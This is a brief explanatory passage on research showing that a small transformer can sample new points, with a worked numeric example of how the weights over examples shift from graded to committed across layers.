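Adibi and colleagues prove that sampling data points is possible, but the game needs a sampler of hidden rules. They also trained a small transformer on points that form the outline and eyes of a face. When they gave it points from a smile, which it had never seen in training, it generated new points along the smile. They acknowledge that their results don't identify the algorithm that trained networks use, and they didn't test whether the internal state held one draw or a distribution.

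Their construction still shows how a network could be graded at one layer and committed at another. Each layer moves the current point, z, a little further from its random start. To choose the direction, it weighs every example xᵢ by

wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖z − t·xᵢ‖² / 2(1 − t)²)

where t rises from near 0 to near 1 through the layers. Suppose the examples are −1 and 1, and z is 0.2. When t is 0.5, the weights are 0.31 and 0.69. When t is 0.9, the same z gives weights of practically 0 and 1. A researcher who examined only the middle layers would find graded weights on both examples, and one who examined only the last layers would find a single choice.
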